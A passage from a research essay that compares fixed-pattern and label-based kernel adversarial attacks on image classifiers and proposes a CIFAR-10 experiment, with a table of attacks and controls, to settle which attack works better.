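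A possible advantage of using labels is control over the result. A fixed pattern tends to push images towards whatever class it resembles, such as "shower curtain". When the HIT paper replaced the circles with a photograph from a chosen class, the attack did not reliably produce that class. The kernel formula has a separate output for every class, so an attacker could in principle raise any one of them. The evidence for this is very weak, however, because the test on cars and planes had only two classes, so any error hit the target, and the test on ten digits did not aim at a chosen digit.

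A second reply is that a pattern drawn without any knowledge of the classes can match the signs of the gradient only by luck, and only a large budget makes up for a poor match. HIT's decline at smaller budgets fits this argument, though its test at 10/255 also used different victim models.

The kernel attack worked on every image at 8/255, but on far simpler networks. No hand-designed pattern was tested on those networks, so the attack's success could reflect how easy they are to fool. This explanation is plausible and has some indirect support.

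The theoretical reply has the most evidence behind it. HIT's success shows that repeated circles disturb many networks, but not where the weakness comes from. The kernel formula gives both the harmful directions and the fragile features from the labelled images and an architecture, so it helps explain adversarial examples even if attackers never choose it over a hand-designed pattern. This explanation has been confirmed only for networks close to those the theory describes.

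### The missing experiment

A single experiment on CIFAR-10 could settle most of this comparison. The dataset's 50,000 training images are few enough for the kernel attack. Half of them would train the victim models. Each attack that uses data would run twice, once with the half used to train the victim models and once with the other half, to measure how much it depends on having the exact training images.

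The victims should include a wide two-layer network, on which the kernel attack ought to work if the code is correct, a ResNet-18, a small transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Each should be trained from several random starting points. The main comparison would use a budget of 8/255, and smaller budgets would help distinguish the attacks if several succeed on nearly every image. The metric would be the share of correctly classified images that the victim misclassifies after the attack, with every attack on a given victim tested on the same images.

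| Attack | What the attacker uses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at full strength | nothing | measures the effect of the amount of change |
| Perlin noise with random settings | nothing | fixed-pattern control |
| HIT | nothing | stronger fixed-pattern control |
| Difference between class averages | labelled images | simplest use of the labels |
| Kernel attack | labelled images, assumed architecture | the method under test |
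| Kernel attack with shuffled labels | the same images, wrong labels | shows whether the labels matter |
| PGD on a self-trained surrogate | the same labelled images | shows what training a model adds |
| Generator trained against that surrogate | the same labelled images | brings in the generator approach |

The researchers would have to choose all settings, including HIT's tile size and when to stop training the surrogate, using networks outside the victim set. They should also give the kernel and surrogate attacks the same total computing time, including preparation. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each success rate would be at most half a percentage point, so differences between random starting points would probably add more uncertainty.

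If the kernel attack did no better than HIT, the labelled data would give an attacker no practical advantage at that budget. If it beat HIT and the version with shuffled labels but fell well short of the surrogate, the labels would be useful, but the kernel would miss weaknesses that training reveals. The most interesting result would be a tie between the kernel and the surrogate on ResNet-18 at a budget where neither succeeds every time. That would be good evidence that the data and the architecture largely determine an ordinary network's weaknesses before training begins.
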